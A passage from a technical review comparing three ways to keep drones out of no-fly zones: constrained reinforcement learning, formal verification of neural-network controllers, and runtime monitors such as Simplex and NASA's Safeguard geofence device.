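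Training on maps up to 2 km across, each with 20 randomly placed zones, took about 9 hours for the feasibility network and 60 hours for the task. Theile and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee compliance, because the feasibility network is itself learned and its checker is approximate. The checker tests only points along the curve, so it can also miss a curve that cuts across the corner of a zone.

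A further problem arises when the legal headings fall into two separate groups. If a zone lies directly ahead, for example, the legal headings might be those 30 to 90 degrees to either side. As the input number goes from 0 to 1, the network has to switch from one group to the other. The output of an ordinary neural network changes continuously, so some inputs near the switch must produce headings that lead into the zone.

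When the policy chose an illegal curve in training, the program returned the aircraft to its previous position and deducted the energy that the tightest permitted turn would have used. Because the policy gains nothing from a move that is undone, even a small penalty is enough to discourage it. A real aircraft can't be returned to where it was five seconds earlier. Theile and colleagues report that the aircraft completed its task more than 80 per cent of the time in training on full-sized maps, but they don't report how often the policy chose an illegal curve.

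### Trained planners and hand-written rules

Training is worthwhile only if the trained controller does better than a competent set of written rules. Alvarez, Brittain and Young (2024) compared the two in *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management*, using simulated air taxis over New York. A program on each aircraft decided whether to continue, divert or turn back. The hazards included low batteries, no-fly zones and regions where poor navigation could cause a loss of control.

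Over 100 simulated days, 95.2 per cent of aircraft reached a landing site with the best learned program, compared with 76.1 per cent with hand-written rules and 46.2 per cent when aircraft followed their original plans. With the learned program, 0.07 per cent of aircraft lost control, compared with 21.8 per cent with the hand-written rules. The hand-written rules relied on local information about hazards and accepted routes below a set risk threshold, so better rules might close part of the gap. Training applied the same penalties to no-fly zones as to loss-of-control regions, but Alvarez and colleagues do not report a separate violation rate for the zones.

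The learned programs needed 266 million hours of simulated flight, or about 30,000 years. At one stage, a program that had learned to avoid the hazard regions lost much of that ability as it got better at saving energy. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Alvarez and colleagues countered it by storing more past experience for reuse and by keeping a new network only if it scored better than the last. Because of this risk, an engineer who adds a rule late in training has to retest the program against all the earlier ones.

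In Gong and Chang's study, a simulated drone collected data from ground equipment in a 500 m square with up to three no-fly zones. Its maximum speed was 10 m/s, but it had to slow to 5 m/s over homes to limit noise. When written rules controlled the drone, it complied well and avoided collisions, but often ran short of energy and returned early. It collected more data with plain reinforcement learning, but sometimes broke the speed limit over homes.

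During training, Gong and Chang's method used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to choose the drone's velocity whenever a building, a no-fly zone or another drone came within sensor range. The network learned from those choices as well as its own. In their plots, the method combines high data collection with few collisions and little speeding. When they used the language model at random times, training failed to settle on a good policy.

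The study's "regulatory violation rate" counts only flights that broke the speed limit over homes. The study counts entering a no-fly zone as a collision, like hitting a building or another drone, so it has no separate figure for zone breaches. The speed limit is a doubtful way to reduce noise, because halving the speed adds 3 dB to the sound exposure level unless the drone becomes quieter.

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, tried a much simpler task. Their program steered one aircraft across a square 40 nautical miles wide, around a circular no-fly zone with a radius of 5 nautical miles in the middle. It lost 200 points for entering the zone and earned 200 for arriving exactly on target. The aircraft avoided the zone in the one flight they show, but they give no violation rate and don't compare the program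 with any other method. The shortest legal route is only about 1.3 nautical miles longer than the straight line, so cutting through the zone offered very little advantage.

### The case for training

The best argument for training is that a trained policy can act early. In the earlier braking example, a monitor that steps in only at the last safe moment, 35.6 m from the zone, has to make the drone brake at 4 m/s² and lean back 22 degrees. A drone that starts to react at 100 m needs only about 1.2 m/s² and a lean of 7 degrees. Training can find this gentler manoeuvre because it scores the whole flight, including the time lost by slowing too soon.

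Mehditabrizi, Samadzad and Sabzekar (2023), in *A deep reinforcement learning approach to assess the low-altitude airspace capacity*, observed similar behavior in a simulated air taxi trained with penalties, which slowed markedly near a restricted zone and then continued to its destination. However, Alvarez and colleagues found that some of their learned detours had odd shapes that might make them unsuitable for real operations.

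Training can also prepare a policy for weak braking. If the simulated drone sometimes manages only 3 m/s², a policy that waits until 35.6 m to brake will enter the zone on those flights and be penalised. Training then favours braking from at least 45 m, or using a sensor reading that reveals the weak braking.

Noise budgets suit constrained training particularly well because both work with totals and averages. An operator can offset a loud flight with quieter ones, and a flight that is 3 dB quieter uses half as much of the fleet's noise budget. A ban on flying over a prison is different, because avoiding the prison on later flights doesn't make up for a violation. In *Certified Learning-Enabled Noise-Aware Motion Planning for Urban Air Mobility* (2025), each aircraft gets a noise budget that the software tracks along the route, but a search algorithm, rather than a trained policy, plans the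 route. A dispatcher could be trained with the same budget as a constraint.

Researchers are also using Signal Temporal Logic (STL) in training. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) builds a reward from STL formulas, so an engineer can write a timed rule once and train the policy on it. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) combines PPO with a monitor that evaluates robustness. A formula states a rule more precisely than a hand-made penalty does, but if its robustness is only one term in the reward, a large enough gain in the other terms can still outweigh a breach.

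### What an average permits

A limit of 0.01 breaches per flight permits 100 breaches in 10,000 flights, and they need not be spread evenly. If 100 of those flights deliver to houses beside a prison, the policy can enter the prison's airspace on every one of them, comply everywhere else, and still meet the limit.

Setting the limit to zero creates a different problem, because the average cost can never be below zero and so the multiplier can never fall. Every accidental breach raises it permanently, and training drifts towards a controller that keeps the drone on the ground. Even with a limit above zero, Tan and colleagues saw a multiplier keep rising, because deep intrusions raised it sharply while safe flights barely lowered it. They fixed this with a cost that levels off as the drone goes deeper into an obstacle.

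A very small limit is hard to enforce because breaches become too rare to measure. Suppose the limit is one breach in 100,000 flights and each training round has 256 flights, the number Tan and colleagues simulated in parallel. A policy exactly at the limit produces a breach in about one round in 390. The multiplier falls slightly in every round without a breach, then rises by about 390 times that amount when one occurs.

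Supporters of training can reply that the limit should apply to something other than an average. An average limit of 0.1 s inside a zone per flight allows 10 s on one flight in a hundred. A limit on the probability of any breach would stop a policy from offsetting a few long intrusions with many clean flights, but it would still permit some breaches. A limit on the worst moment is stricter. Theile and colleagues state their problem this way, requiring every step of every possible flight to stay within bounds, although their trained policy doesn't guarantee this.

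Tan and colleagues approximate the worst moment with a formula called *log-mean-exp*. For costs *c*₁ to *c*ₙ over the *n* steps of a flight, it is

(1 ÷ κ) × ln[(e^(κ*c*₁) + … + e^(κ*c*ₙ)) ÷ *n*].

The exponentials give the highest costs the most weight, and a larger κ brings the result closer to the maximum. Suppose a flight has 300 steps, with a cost of 1 on a single step and 0 on the rest. The ordinary average is 0.003, which barely reflects the breach. With κ = 20, the value Tan and colleagues used, log-mean-exp gives 0.71. Log-mean-exp changes smoothly, unlike the maximum, which makes training easier.

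To test the measure, they paired each flight that entered an obstacle with each flight that didn't. Log-mean-exp scored the colliding flight as worse in 99.8 per cent of pairs, while the total cost did so in 69.7 per cent. They also trained policies with CGPO, an existing method that limits total cost. With a strict limit, only 10.3 per cent of flights reached the goal, and with a loose one, 92.75 per cent entered an obstacle.

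A limit on the worst moment is better for no-fly zones, but training can apply it only to the flights it simulates. Tan and colleagues set a limit of 0.35 on their measure, yet the finished policy averaged 0.57 in the main test, probably because every test route had an obstacle in the way, while the training routes were random. Their proof doesn't rule this out. Under its assumptions, training keeps returning to policies that meet the limit to within any chosen tolerance, but the last policy need not be one of them, and the proof covers only the problem used in training.

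### Zones drawn after training

Authorities add and move zones long after a manufacturer has trained its policy. A policy can avoid a new zone only if the zone's position is one of its inputs, and only if training varied that input. Mehmeti and colleagues gave their network the coordinates of the zone's centre and found that its output was most sensitive to them when the aircraft was near the zone. But the zone never moved in training, so this sensitivity is not evidence that the aircraft would avoid a zone elsewhere.

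Theile and colleagues drew new zones for every training map, and their aircraft also completed hand-designed maps. Tan and colleagues run the same small network on each obstacle and combine the results, so the policy accepts any number of obstacles in any order. Both designs let an operator load a new map without retraining.

Real zones have details that these networks can't take as input. Theile's aircraft accepts only rectangles aligned with the map. The invented chemical plant TST-001 covers 90,000 m², but the smallest such rectangle around it covers 120,000 m², so using that rectangle would close a third more airspace than the authority did. Zones also have active hours, and operators can enter some of them with permission. Ordinary software can handle those conditions before and during the flight by passing the network only the zones that currently forbid entry. The learned policy then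 has to handle only geometry, which is all these studies trained it to do.

Even so, a trained policy can still enter obstacles on a map unlike those it was trained on. In the test with eight obstacles, Tan's policy reached nearly every goal, but on about one flight in twenty it went at least 19 cm inside an obstacle. On the easier maps, it entered an obstacle on fewer than one flight in 200. The success rate showed little of that decline, so an engineer who tests a policy on new zones has to count breaches separately.

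Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles in the policy's input, which needs no retraining. Adding 20 cm around each one would keep many of those flights outside the true boundary, but it would also shrink a 50 cm gap to 10 cm. No-fly zones are usually much farther apart, so a drone operator can use a wider margin. To choose that margin, the operator needs to know the deepest intrusion the policy could ever make, but test flights show only the deepest one so far.

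## The view that compliance should be proved before flight

Supporters of formal verification want to prove before take-off that a policy can't fly the drone into a no-fly zone, rather than estimate its deepest intrusion from test flights.

### What a proof has to cover

An engineer first has to define the allowed starting states, the allowed disturbances (such as gusts up to a certain strength) and the length of the flight, *T*. If *d*(*t*) is the drone's signed distance from the zone at time *t*, the claim to prove is

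for every allowed start, every allowed disturbance and every *t* from 0 to *T*: *d*(*t*) > 0.

A verification tool usually looks for a *counterexample*, a starting state and a sequence of disturbances that take the drone into the zone. If it finds one, the claim that the drone stays out of the zone is false, and the engineer has a specific flight to study. If it shows that no counterexample exists, the claim is proved. The tool can also fail to settle the question, either because it runs out of time or because its bounds are too loose.

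Suppose the drone in the braking example starts at least 40 m from the zone at no more than 15 m/s, and a tailwind can reduce its braking by up to 0.5 m/s². If the controller always commands at least 4 m/s² of braking, the drone brakes at 3.5 m/s² or more. It then stops within 7.5 + 15² ÷ (2 × 3.5) = 39.6 m, about 40 cm short of the zone. A tool still has to prove from the network's weights that the controller always commands at least 4 m/s².

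### Bounds through two neurons

Each neuron in a network adds up its inputs, multiplied by trained weights, and adds a constant. Many networks then apply a *ReLU*, which replaces a negative result with zero. Take a tiny braking controller that reads the drone's speed *v* and has two such neurons:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*v* − 13)
*h*₂ = ReLU(*v* − 14)
braking = 4.2 + *h*₁ − *h*₂

The controller commands 4.2, 5.2 and 5.2 m/s² when tested at 13, 14 and 15 m/s. These tests don't prove that it commands at least 4 m/s² at every speed in that range, because they leave infinitely many speeds untested.

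*Interval arithmetic* covers them all by carrying a lowest and a highest value through the network. Over this range of speeds, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2 and *h*₂ between 0 and 1, so the method calculates the lowest possible braking as 4.2 + 0 − 1 = 3.2 m/s², which is too weak. These values of *h*₁ and *h*₂ can't occur together, because *h*₁ is 0 only at 13 m/s and *h*₂ is 1 only at 15 m/s. The method combines them because it doesn't track that both neurons receive the same speed as input.

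One remedy is to split the range and bound each part separately.

| Speed (m/s) | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Bounds on braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 15 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 3.2 to 6.2 |
| 13 to 14 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 4.2 to 5.2 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 4.2 to 6.2 |

Both halves stay above 4, so a single split proves the claim. The upper bound of 6.2 still exceeds the true maximum of 5.2, but the claim doesn't depend on the upper bound.

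The other remedy is to keep each bound as a formula in *v*. Over the full range, *h*₁ equals *v* − 13, and *h*₂ never exceeds (*v* − 13) ÷ 2, which is the straight line joining its values at the two ends. The braking is then at least 4.2 + (*v* − 13) ÷ 2, which is never below 4.2. This proves the claim without a split. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the neural network verification competitions of 2025 and 2026, combines linear bounds like these with splitting.

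Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks. Each ReLU neuron is either on, passing its sum through, or off, giving zero. While no neuron switches, the network computes a linear formula, so each on-off pattern that can occur gives a region with its own formula. The two-neuron controller has two such regions between 13 and 15 m/s. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, conceivable patterns. Most can never occur, but there are too many to check one by one, so a tool has to rule them out in large groups.

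### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

An *SMT solver* is a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, or proves that none exist. For the two-neuron controller, an engineer would ask it for a speed between 13 and 15 m/s at which the braking is below 4. Reluplex, published in 2017, was the first SMT-based solver designed specifically for neural networks, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). Reluplex first looks for a solution while ignoring some of the ReLU conditions, then repairs those the solution breaks, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when repairs keep failing.

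The Reluplex paper tested its method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's researchers had trained 45 networks to replace a large lookup table. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, takes five numbers describing the encounter with another aircraft as input, and scores five possible turn instructions. The paper defines ten properties that the scores should satisfy. Some of the paper's checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

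Tools have improved a great deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three of the 13 tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. One of the three was Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

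These queries are about single decisions. A property of ACAS Xu concerns the scores the network gives for one range of inputs, not where the aircraft is ten seconds later. An airspace rule applies to the whole flight, during which the network may make thousands of decisions, each depending on the results of the last.

### Following the drone step by step

To prove something about a whole flight, a tool has to bound the network and the drone's motion together. It calculates the *reachable set*, which contains all the states the drone could get to from the given starting states within a given time. The calculation repeats the same steps for each decision:

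1. Begin with a region that contains every state the drone could be in.
2. Bound the commands that the network could give in that region.
3. Put the region and the commands into the equations of motion, add the disturbances, and find a new region that contains every possible result.
4. Check that the drone could not have entered the zone at any moment during the step.

If the regions stay clear of the zone until time *T*, the claim is proved. Each new region usually has to be larger than the true reachable set, because the exact shape is too complicated to store, and the excess carries over into the next step.

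The two-neuron problem then returns in a worse form. Suppose the drone's speed is off by up to 1 m/s in either direction, and at each step the controller corrects half the error, so the true error halves every time. A tool that uses plain intervals records that the error is between −1 and 1 m/s and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s, but not how the correction depends on the error. It has to allow for an error of 1 m/s with a correction of 0.5 m/s in the wrong direction, so its bound grows to 1.5 m/s. After ten steps, the true error is at most 1 mm/s, but the bound is 58 m/s.

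Better tools track how the command depends on the state. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, stores regions as *polynomial zonotopes*, which are shapes described by polynomials. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with polynomial bounds on the motion. These methods slow the growth of the regions but don't stop it. A tool can also cut the starting region into smaller pieces and follow each one, but halving the range of each of six quantities already gives 64 pieces.

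### What the tools can prove about aircraft

In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compare four such tools on 12 control problems. The quadrotor problem has 12 state variables and a network with three layers of 64 neurons, which chooses a new command every 0.1 s. The drone starts level, within 0.4 m of a reference point along each axis and moving at no more than 0.4 m/s in any of three directions. The tool has to prove that the drone settles at the right height within 5 s. In another problem, a simple robot drives around a square obstacle to a goal in 6 s. In the airplane problem, the tool checks whether an aircraft stays within limits on sideways movement and tilt for 2 s.

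| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor height | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 3,466 s | Undecided |
| Obstacle, ordinary training | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 135 s | Not proved |
| Obstacle, set-based training | Proved in 2.3 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 7.6 s |
| Airplane limits | Refuted in 6.8 s | Refuted in 6.1 s | Refuted in 1.9 s |

CROWN-Reach took almost an hour on the quadrotor because it split the starting region into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the claim only when each starting range was a hundred times narrower. Because there are six such ranges, its proof covers a trillionth of the original volume and doesn't apply to a drone that starts 5 mm off.

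The obstacle problem is the closest to a no-fly zone. The two networks are the same size, but the researchers trained one on whole sets of nearby states instead of single states, and CORA checked that network about 180 times faster. Engineers who want a proof can therefore train networks that are faster to check, so the view that compliance belongs in training conflicts less than it seems to with the view that compliance needs a proof.

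According to Sasaki and colleagues, the returning tools proved, refuted and failed to decide essentially the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach became faster. No network in the competition had more than a thousand neurons. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a comparison of methods for aircraft collision avoidance, which similarly found that no existing tool both scales to large problems and always reaches an answer.

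The number of decisions can be a bigger obstacle to proof than the size of the network. In one problem, a controller must balance a pole on a cart for 10 s with a new command every 0.02 s, or 500 steps. Only CORA proved it, and only with each starting range cut to 40 per cent of its original width. The Delft racing drone's network is about the same size as the quadrotor problem's, but it runs 500 times a second, so a proof covering 5 s of flight would take 2,500 steps, compared with 50 for the quadrotor problem.

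Small details of the model can also reverse the result of a proof. Three tools proved that a network brings a swinging pendulum into a required range in time. The fourth, immrax, refuted the same claim. Immrax can only model a network that updates its command continuously, whereas the others modelled one that updates it every 0.05 s. An engineer therefore has to check that the timing in the proof matches the real drone's.

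### Proofs without a time limit

A tool doesn't have to follow the drone step by step if someone supplies a *Lyapunov function*, a number calculated from the drone's state that is a little like energy. The tool proves that this number falls during one step from any state in a region. The drone then can't leave the region where the number is below its starting value, however long it flies. The bounds cover only one step, so they don't widen over the flight.

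*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem of this kind for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The combined network has six inputs and only 275 parameters. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 queries, proving 68 and refuting 12. No other tool proved any, which shows that a network with few parameters can still be hard to verify. The problem replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network, so how well the proof applies to the real drone depends on how closely that network imitates it.

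Finding a suitable function is the difficult part. Researchers often train it together with the controller, then ask a verification tool whether it works.

### An AI flight planner at fortiss

The proofs so far concern controllers, but a planner can break an airspace rule by itself if it draws a route through a no-fly zone. Bouchekir, Guzman Cancimance and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification for Safe AI-based Flight Planning for UAVs*, studied this problem at fortiss, a research institute in Munich. Their planner used Temporal Plan Networks, which are graphs of possible actions and their time limits. They counted a plan as safe if its next action did not violate a constraint such as a no-fly zone.

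Bouchekir and colleagues used an SMT solver to check the low-level requirements and PVS, the proof checker that NASA used for its polygon software, to check the design requirements of the planning component. This division makes sense because a solver searches for counterexamples automatically, while PVS can prove more general statements but needs a person to guide it. The team wanted the results to serve as evidence in a wider argument that the planner is safe.

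Checking the next action is enough only if the planner's constraints account for the drone's stopping distance. An action that ends 30 m from a zone at 15 m/s crosses no boundary, but the drone needs 35.6 m to stop, so every possible next action breaks the rule.

### Letting the solver place the zones

Most proofs assume a fixed map. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues instead fixed the drone's policy and used a solver to search for a placement of zones and obstacles that would make the drone fail. If the solver finds none, the policy works for every placement in the permitted range, including zones that an authority has not yet drawn.

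The drone moves one cell at a time through a three-dimensional grid, and each move uses battery. Its hand-written policy is to take the step that brings it closer to the destination, climb if an obstacle is in the way, and step sideways if a no-fly zone is in the way. The mission fails if the drone enters a no-fly zone or an obstacle, flies too high, runs out of battery, or doesn't land at its destination within a set number of steps. The solver was Z3, a widely used SMT solver from Microsoft.

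Ul Ain and colleagues allowed one to four obstacles and one to four zones. They used two sets of permitted positions, "safe" ones away from the drone's normal route and "risky" ones on or near it. On a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, all 3,643 completed "safe" queries had no counterexample, and all 3,526 "risky" queries had one. The slowest query took under 10 seconds. Simulation could not check every arrangement, because four zones in the "safe" ranges can be arranged in more than 10¹⁵ ways.

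The perfect split is less impressive than it looks. In the published "safe" example, every zone and obstacle has a *y* coordinate of at least 38 and the route never goes above 28, so they clearly don't meet. In the "risky" queries, the solver had to find only one bad placement among a great many. The method would be most useful for zones near the route that a good policy could still avoid, but neither group of queries tests those cases separately.

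The study describes 16 combinations of zones and obstacles, with one query for each, but does not explain how they became thousands. Under the written policy, the drone checks the next cell and sidesteps a zone instead of entering it, but in the published counterexample the drone flies into one. The experiments may have used a simpler, fixed route.

An SMT solver finds no counterexample when a property holds, but also when the conditions contradict each other. The second case may apply to the smallest grid. The published "safe" ranges place every obstacle at least 40 cells along the *x* axis, which is impossible on a grid of 25 × 25 × 25. Unless Ul Ain and colleagues adjusted the ranges, the 39,050 queries without a counterexample on that grid prove nothing. The ranges do fit the 100-cell grid. A simple safeguard is to first check that the solver can find a valid obstacle placement, and to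 trust the main result only if it can.

The model also leaves out speed, so the drone can stop or turn within a single cell. It checks only the cell the drone occupies at each step, not the path between cells, so it could miss a drone that cuts across the corner of a zone. Ul Ain and colleagues chose this level of detail to find mistakes in a mission policy before anyone picks a particular drone. It suits that purpose, but a real drone that needs 35.6 m to stop could still enter a zone while following a policy that passed.

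### Why a learned controller is harder to check

The Bremen policy consists of three readable rules, which an engineer can translate almost word for word into conditions for the solver. When the solver finds a counterexample, the engineer can see which rule caused it and rewrite that rule. A learned controller has no such rules. If a tool finds a speed at which the controller brakes too weakly, no single weight is the cause, and engineers usually retrain the network with more examples of that situation.

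Retraining changes the network, so the old proof no longer applies. In the two-neuron controller, changing the constant from 4.2 to 3.9 lets the braking at 13 m/s fall below 4. If the new proof takes CORA's 33 seconds, the engineer can run it after every training session. The problem is more serious if the tool fails on the new network, or if an operator loads a new policy from a memory card without running any tool. A partial remedy is to prove the claim for a range of weights instead of exact values, so that the proof still holds after any change within that range. Ladner and colleagues list this among the abilities of NNV, a competing tool.

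When a controller uses camera images, even stating the claim to be proved is difficult. An engineer can write "every speed from 13 to 15 m/s" as two inequalities, but nobody has a formula for every image a camera could take 40 m from a prison wall, in any season, light or weather. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and almost all combinations of their values look like noise.

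Researchers have avoided this problem for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. They trained a second network to generate the camera's view from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The combined network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs. Nine tools in the 2026 competition settled all 60 queries about it, proving 59 and refuting one. The proofs cover only views that the second network can generate, so they exclude fog and low sun if its training images contained neither. Most no-fly zones are invisible anyway, and a drone that avoids them by coordinates uses its camera only to work out its position.

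Authorities can also redraw a zone after the proof is complete. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) addresses this with a *barrier function*, a number that must stay above zero for the drone to be safe. A network calculates this number from quantities such as the distance to an obstacle, the closing speed and the obstacle's radius, so the network needs no retraining for a new map. For a simple model that moves in a plane, the verification covers radii from 0.6 to 1.5 m and closing speeds up to about 3.5 m/s. A stadium zone with a radius of three nautical miles, or a drone flying at 15 m/s, would need a new proof over wider ranges.

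### Whether to trust the tool

Verification tools are large programs and can have bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 2,637 correct answers and 94 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such faulty answer, and Vibecheck gave none. The published total doesn't separate faulty counterexamples, which waste engineers' time, from false proofs, which could lead to a drone entering a prison's airspace.

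Rounding can invalidate these proofs, as it can the polygon proofs. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a result very close to the limit can change depending on which software runs the network. An engineer can allow for this by proving slightly more than the rule requires, for example braking of 4.1 m/s² instead of 4.

The competition's organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. That would remove most of the need to trust the tool itself, even if an AI agent wrote it. Vibecheck's clean record is encouraging, but a regulator could hardly accept it in place of such a proof.

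### The case for small policies

Flight policies can be very small, which gives supporters of proof a good answer to the worry about network size. RAPTOR has 2,084 parameters, about a sixth as many as one of the ACAS Xu networks that tools now check in under two minutes per query. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) applies step-by-step reachability to a simulated quadrotor controlled by a network with two layers of 32 neurons. The network learned to fly to a target around two spherical obstacles by imitating a conventional controller.

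RAPTOR would still be harder to check than its size suggests, because a tool has to bound the controller's memory as well as the drone's motion. It would also need a separate proof for each type of drone it flies, or a single proof that covers every weight and motor strength in a range.

RAPTOR's inputs include no map, so no tool can prove from the policy alone that the drone avoids a zone. A tool could instead supply the worst-case tracking error that the planning method of Pant and colleagues needs. For example, it might prove that the drone never strays more than 2 m from its path, as long as the path stays within certain speed and turning limits. The planner would then only have to keep each path more than 2 m outside every zone. If an authority moved a zone, the operator would have to plan a new route but could reuse the proof.

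This is the most promising use of proof for learned flight controllers, because the part that is hard to prove stays the same from one flight to the next. The quadrotor result in the 2026 competition falls well short of this, because the drone starts almost at rest and has to settle at one height, and its equations of motion omit wind.

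## The view that a trusted monitor should override the controller in flight

Supporters of *runtime assurance* let the learned controller fly the drone and add a small, trusted monitor that overrides it whenever the drone is about to cross a limit. Their central claim is that a correct monitor keeps the drone within its limits even when the controller makes mistakes, so they don't try to prove anything about the controller. Because the monitor does only some geometry and a braking calculation, engineers can check it far more thoroughly than a network's weights. They also don't have to repeat the check when someone retrains the network or loads a new policy.

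### The Simplex design

Most of these systems descend from Simplex, a design from the 1990s with a main controller, a fallback controller and a rule for switching between them. The main controller can be a neural network, while the fallback controller is simple and trusted but usually performs less well. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) call a state recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the vehicle safe from there. At each step, the monitor predicts the state that the main controller's next command would lead to. The command goes through if that state is recoverable; otherwise, the fallback controller takes over. ASTM International's standard F3269 covers designs of this kind.

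For the drone flying at 15 m/s towards a no-fly zone, the simplest fallback is to brake at 4 m/s² until it hovers. The drone needs 35.6 m to react and stop, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback while the drone is at least that far from the zone. A monitor that runs every 0.1 s has to add 1.5 m to this distance, because the drone may pass the 35.6 m mark just after a check.

The same calculation works for height. With the same delay and braking, a drone climbing at 5 m/s needs 5² ÷ 8 + 2.5 = 5.6 m to stop, so the monitor has to act at about 116 m to keep the drone below the American ceiling of 122 m.

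The fallback controller has to command the motors itself. If it only sent a "brake" command to the learned controller, a network that brakes at 3 m/s² would still carry the drone into the zone. The Delft racing network commands the motors directly, so a fallback for that drone would need its own attitude control. PX4 already includes a classical controller, and the user can switch to it from the experimental neural network at any time. A Simplex monitor would make that switch automatically. Engineers would still have to show that the classical controller can brake at 4 m/s² from any tilt and rotation the network might leave the drone in.

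### Limits on closing speed

A monitor can also slow the drone gradually, without waiting for the last safe moment. Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *A Geofence Violation Prevention Mechanism for Small UAS*, describe a NASA method that limits the *closing speed*, the part of the drone's velocity that points at the boundary. For a closing speed *c*, braking *a* and a time Δ between position updates, the drone needs a distance of

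*d* = *c*Δ + *c*² ÷ (2*a*),

plus an allowance for position error. Solving for *c* gives the highest closing speed allowed at each distance:

*c* = *a* × (√(Δ² + 2*d* ÷ *a*) − Δ).

Using the example's 0.5 s delay for Δ and 4 m/s² for *a*, and assuming an exact position, the limits are:

| Distance from the zone (m) | Highest closing speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 35.6 | 15.0 |
| 20 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 7.2 |
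| 5 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1.5 |

The drone can still fly fast alongside a zone. At 15 m/s and an angle of 30 degrees to the edge, its closing speed is only 7.5 m/s, so it doesn't have to slow down until it is 10.8 m away.

Balachandran and colleagues used the proof checker PVS to prove that a drone obeying the limit stays clear of a straight edge. The proof assumes that position error and the time between updates are negligible, so it covers the braking term but not the 7.5 m the drone flies before braking.

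Real zones have several edges, and Balachandran and colleagues found that meeting every edge's limit at once around a keep-out zone is often difficult or impossible. They therefore apply the limit only to edges that the drone is approaching and could reach by flying straight at them. When the nearest point is a corner, they use the average direction of its two edges.

To enforce the limit, a filter multiplies the commanded velocity by the largest number between 0 and 1 that keeps the predicted closing speed legal over the next few moments. In simulation, a noisy stand-in for a human pilot flew a drone around a fenced-off structure at about 1 m/s. The drone entered the fenced area in several places without the filter and never with it. But because the filter reduces the whole velocity, it also slows harmless motion along the fence.

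A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so Balachandran and colleagues replace the braking distance with a turning radius. For a level turn at speed *v*, the radius is

*v*² ÷ (*g* × tan(bank angle)), where *g* is 9.81 m/s².

Theile's aircraft has a turn radius of 41 m at 20 m/s and 45 degrees of bank. With half a second's delay, an aircraft flying straight at a boundary has to start its turn 51 m away, or earlier if it takes longer to roll into the bank. After the turn it has to keep moving. The natural fallback is to fly in circles, which takes a space at least 82 m wide, so the aircraft could not legally circle in an approved corridor 60 m wide.

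### Safeguard

NASA also built a monitor as a separate device that works with many kinds of drone. Commercial geofences usually run on the autopilot's processor and use its sensors, so if the autopilot fails, the geofence fails too. NASA's device, which Young, Dill and colleagues describe in *SAFEGUARD*, has its own computer and positioning, including a ground-based radio system for places where satellite signals are poor. The operator loads one keep-in zone and any number of keep-out zones before the flight.

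Safeguard draws two boundaries outside each keep-out zone. It calculates how far the drone would travel if its motors lost power, and puts the *terminate boundary* at that distance. The *warning boundary* lies farther out, by a factor the operator sets. At the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot to turn away. If the drone reaches the terminate boundary, a separate mechanism cuts the power, opens a parachute or forces a landing.

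Cutting the power needs more room than braking unless the drone is flying low. Without air resistance, a drone flying at 15 m/s would fall from 30 m in 2.5 s and travel 37 m forward. From 100 m it would travel 68 m, almost twice the 35.6 m it needs to brake. Power cuts also endanger people below. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues consider power cuts suitable over an empty field but suggest a parachute near populated areas.

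The proofs cover only part of the software. NASA's team specified the main functions formally and proved many of their components correct, such as the test for whether a ray crosses an edge. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, and Dill and colleagues acknowledge that a complete proof of the ray method is difficult. The team compared the real code with the specification by running both on 500 polygons with 200 points each. Where the results disagreed, the team checked that the point lay very close to an edge. As a second check, Safeguard counts how many times the zone's outline winds around the drone.

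The team then flew Safeguard on an eight-rotor drone at NASA's Langley campus in Virginia. In the first flights, Safeguard only recorded its signals while the drone repeatedly crossed the boundary of a keep-in zone, and there were no false alarms or missed detections. In another test, the drone flew along a street at 8 m/s and a height of 30 m, on a route planned to cross a keep-out zone at an intersection. Safeguard's warning made the drone stop and back away. The autopilot then resumed the route, and the drone approached twice more, getting closer each time because it was flying more slowly. Finally, the team simulated an autopilot that did not respond to the warning, and Safeguard's terminate signal made the drone land before it reached the zone.

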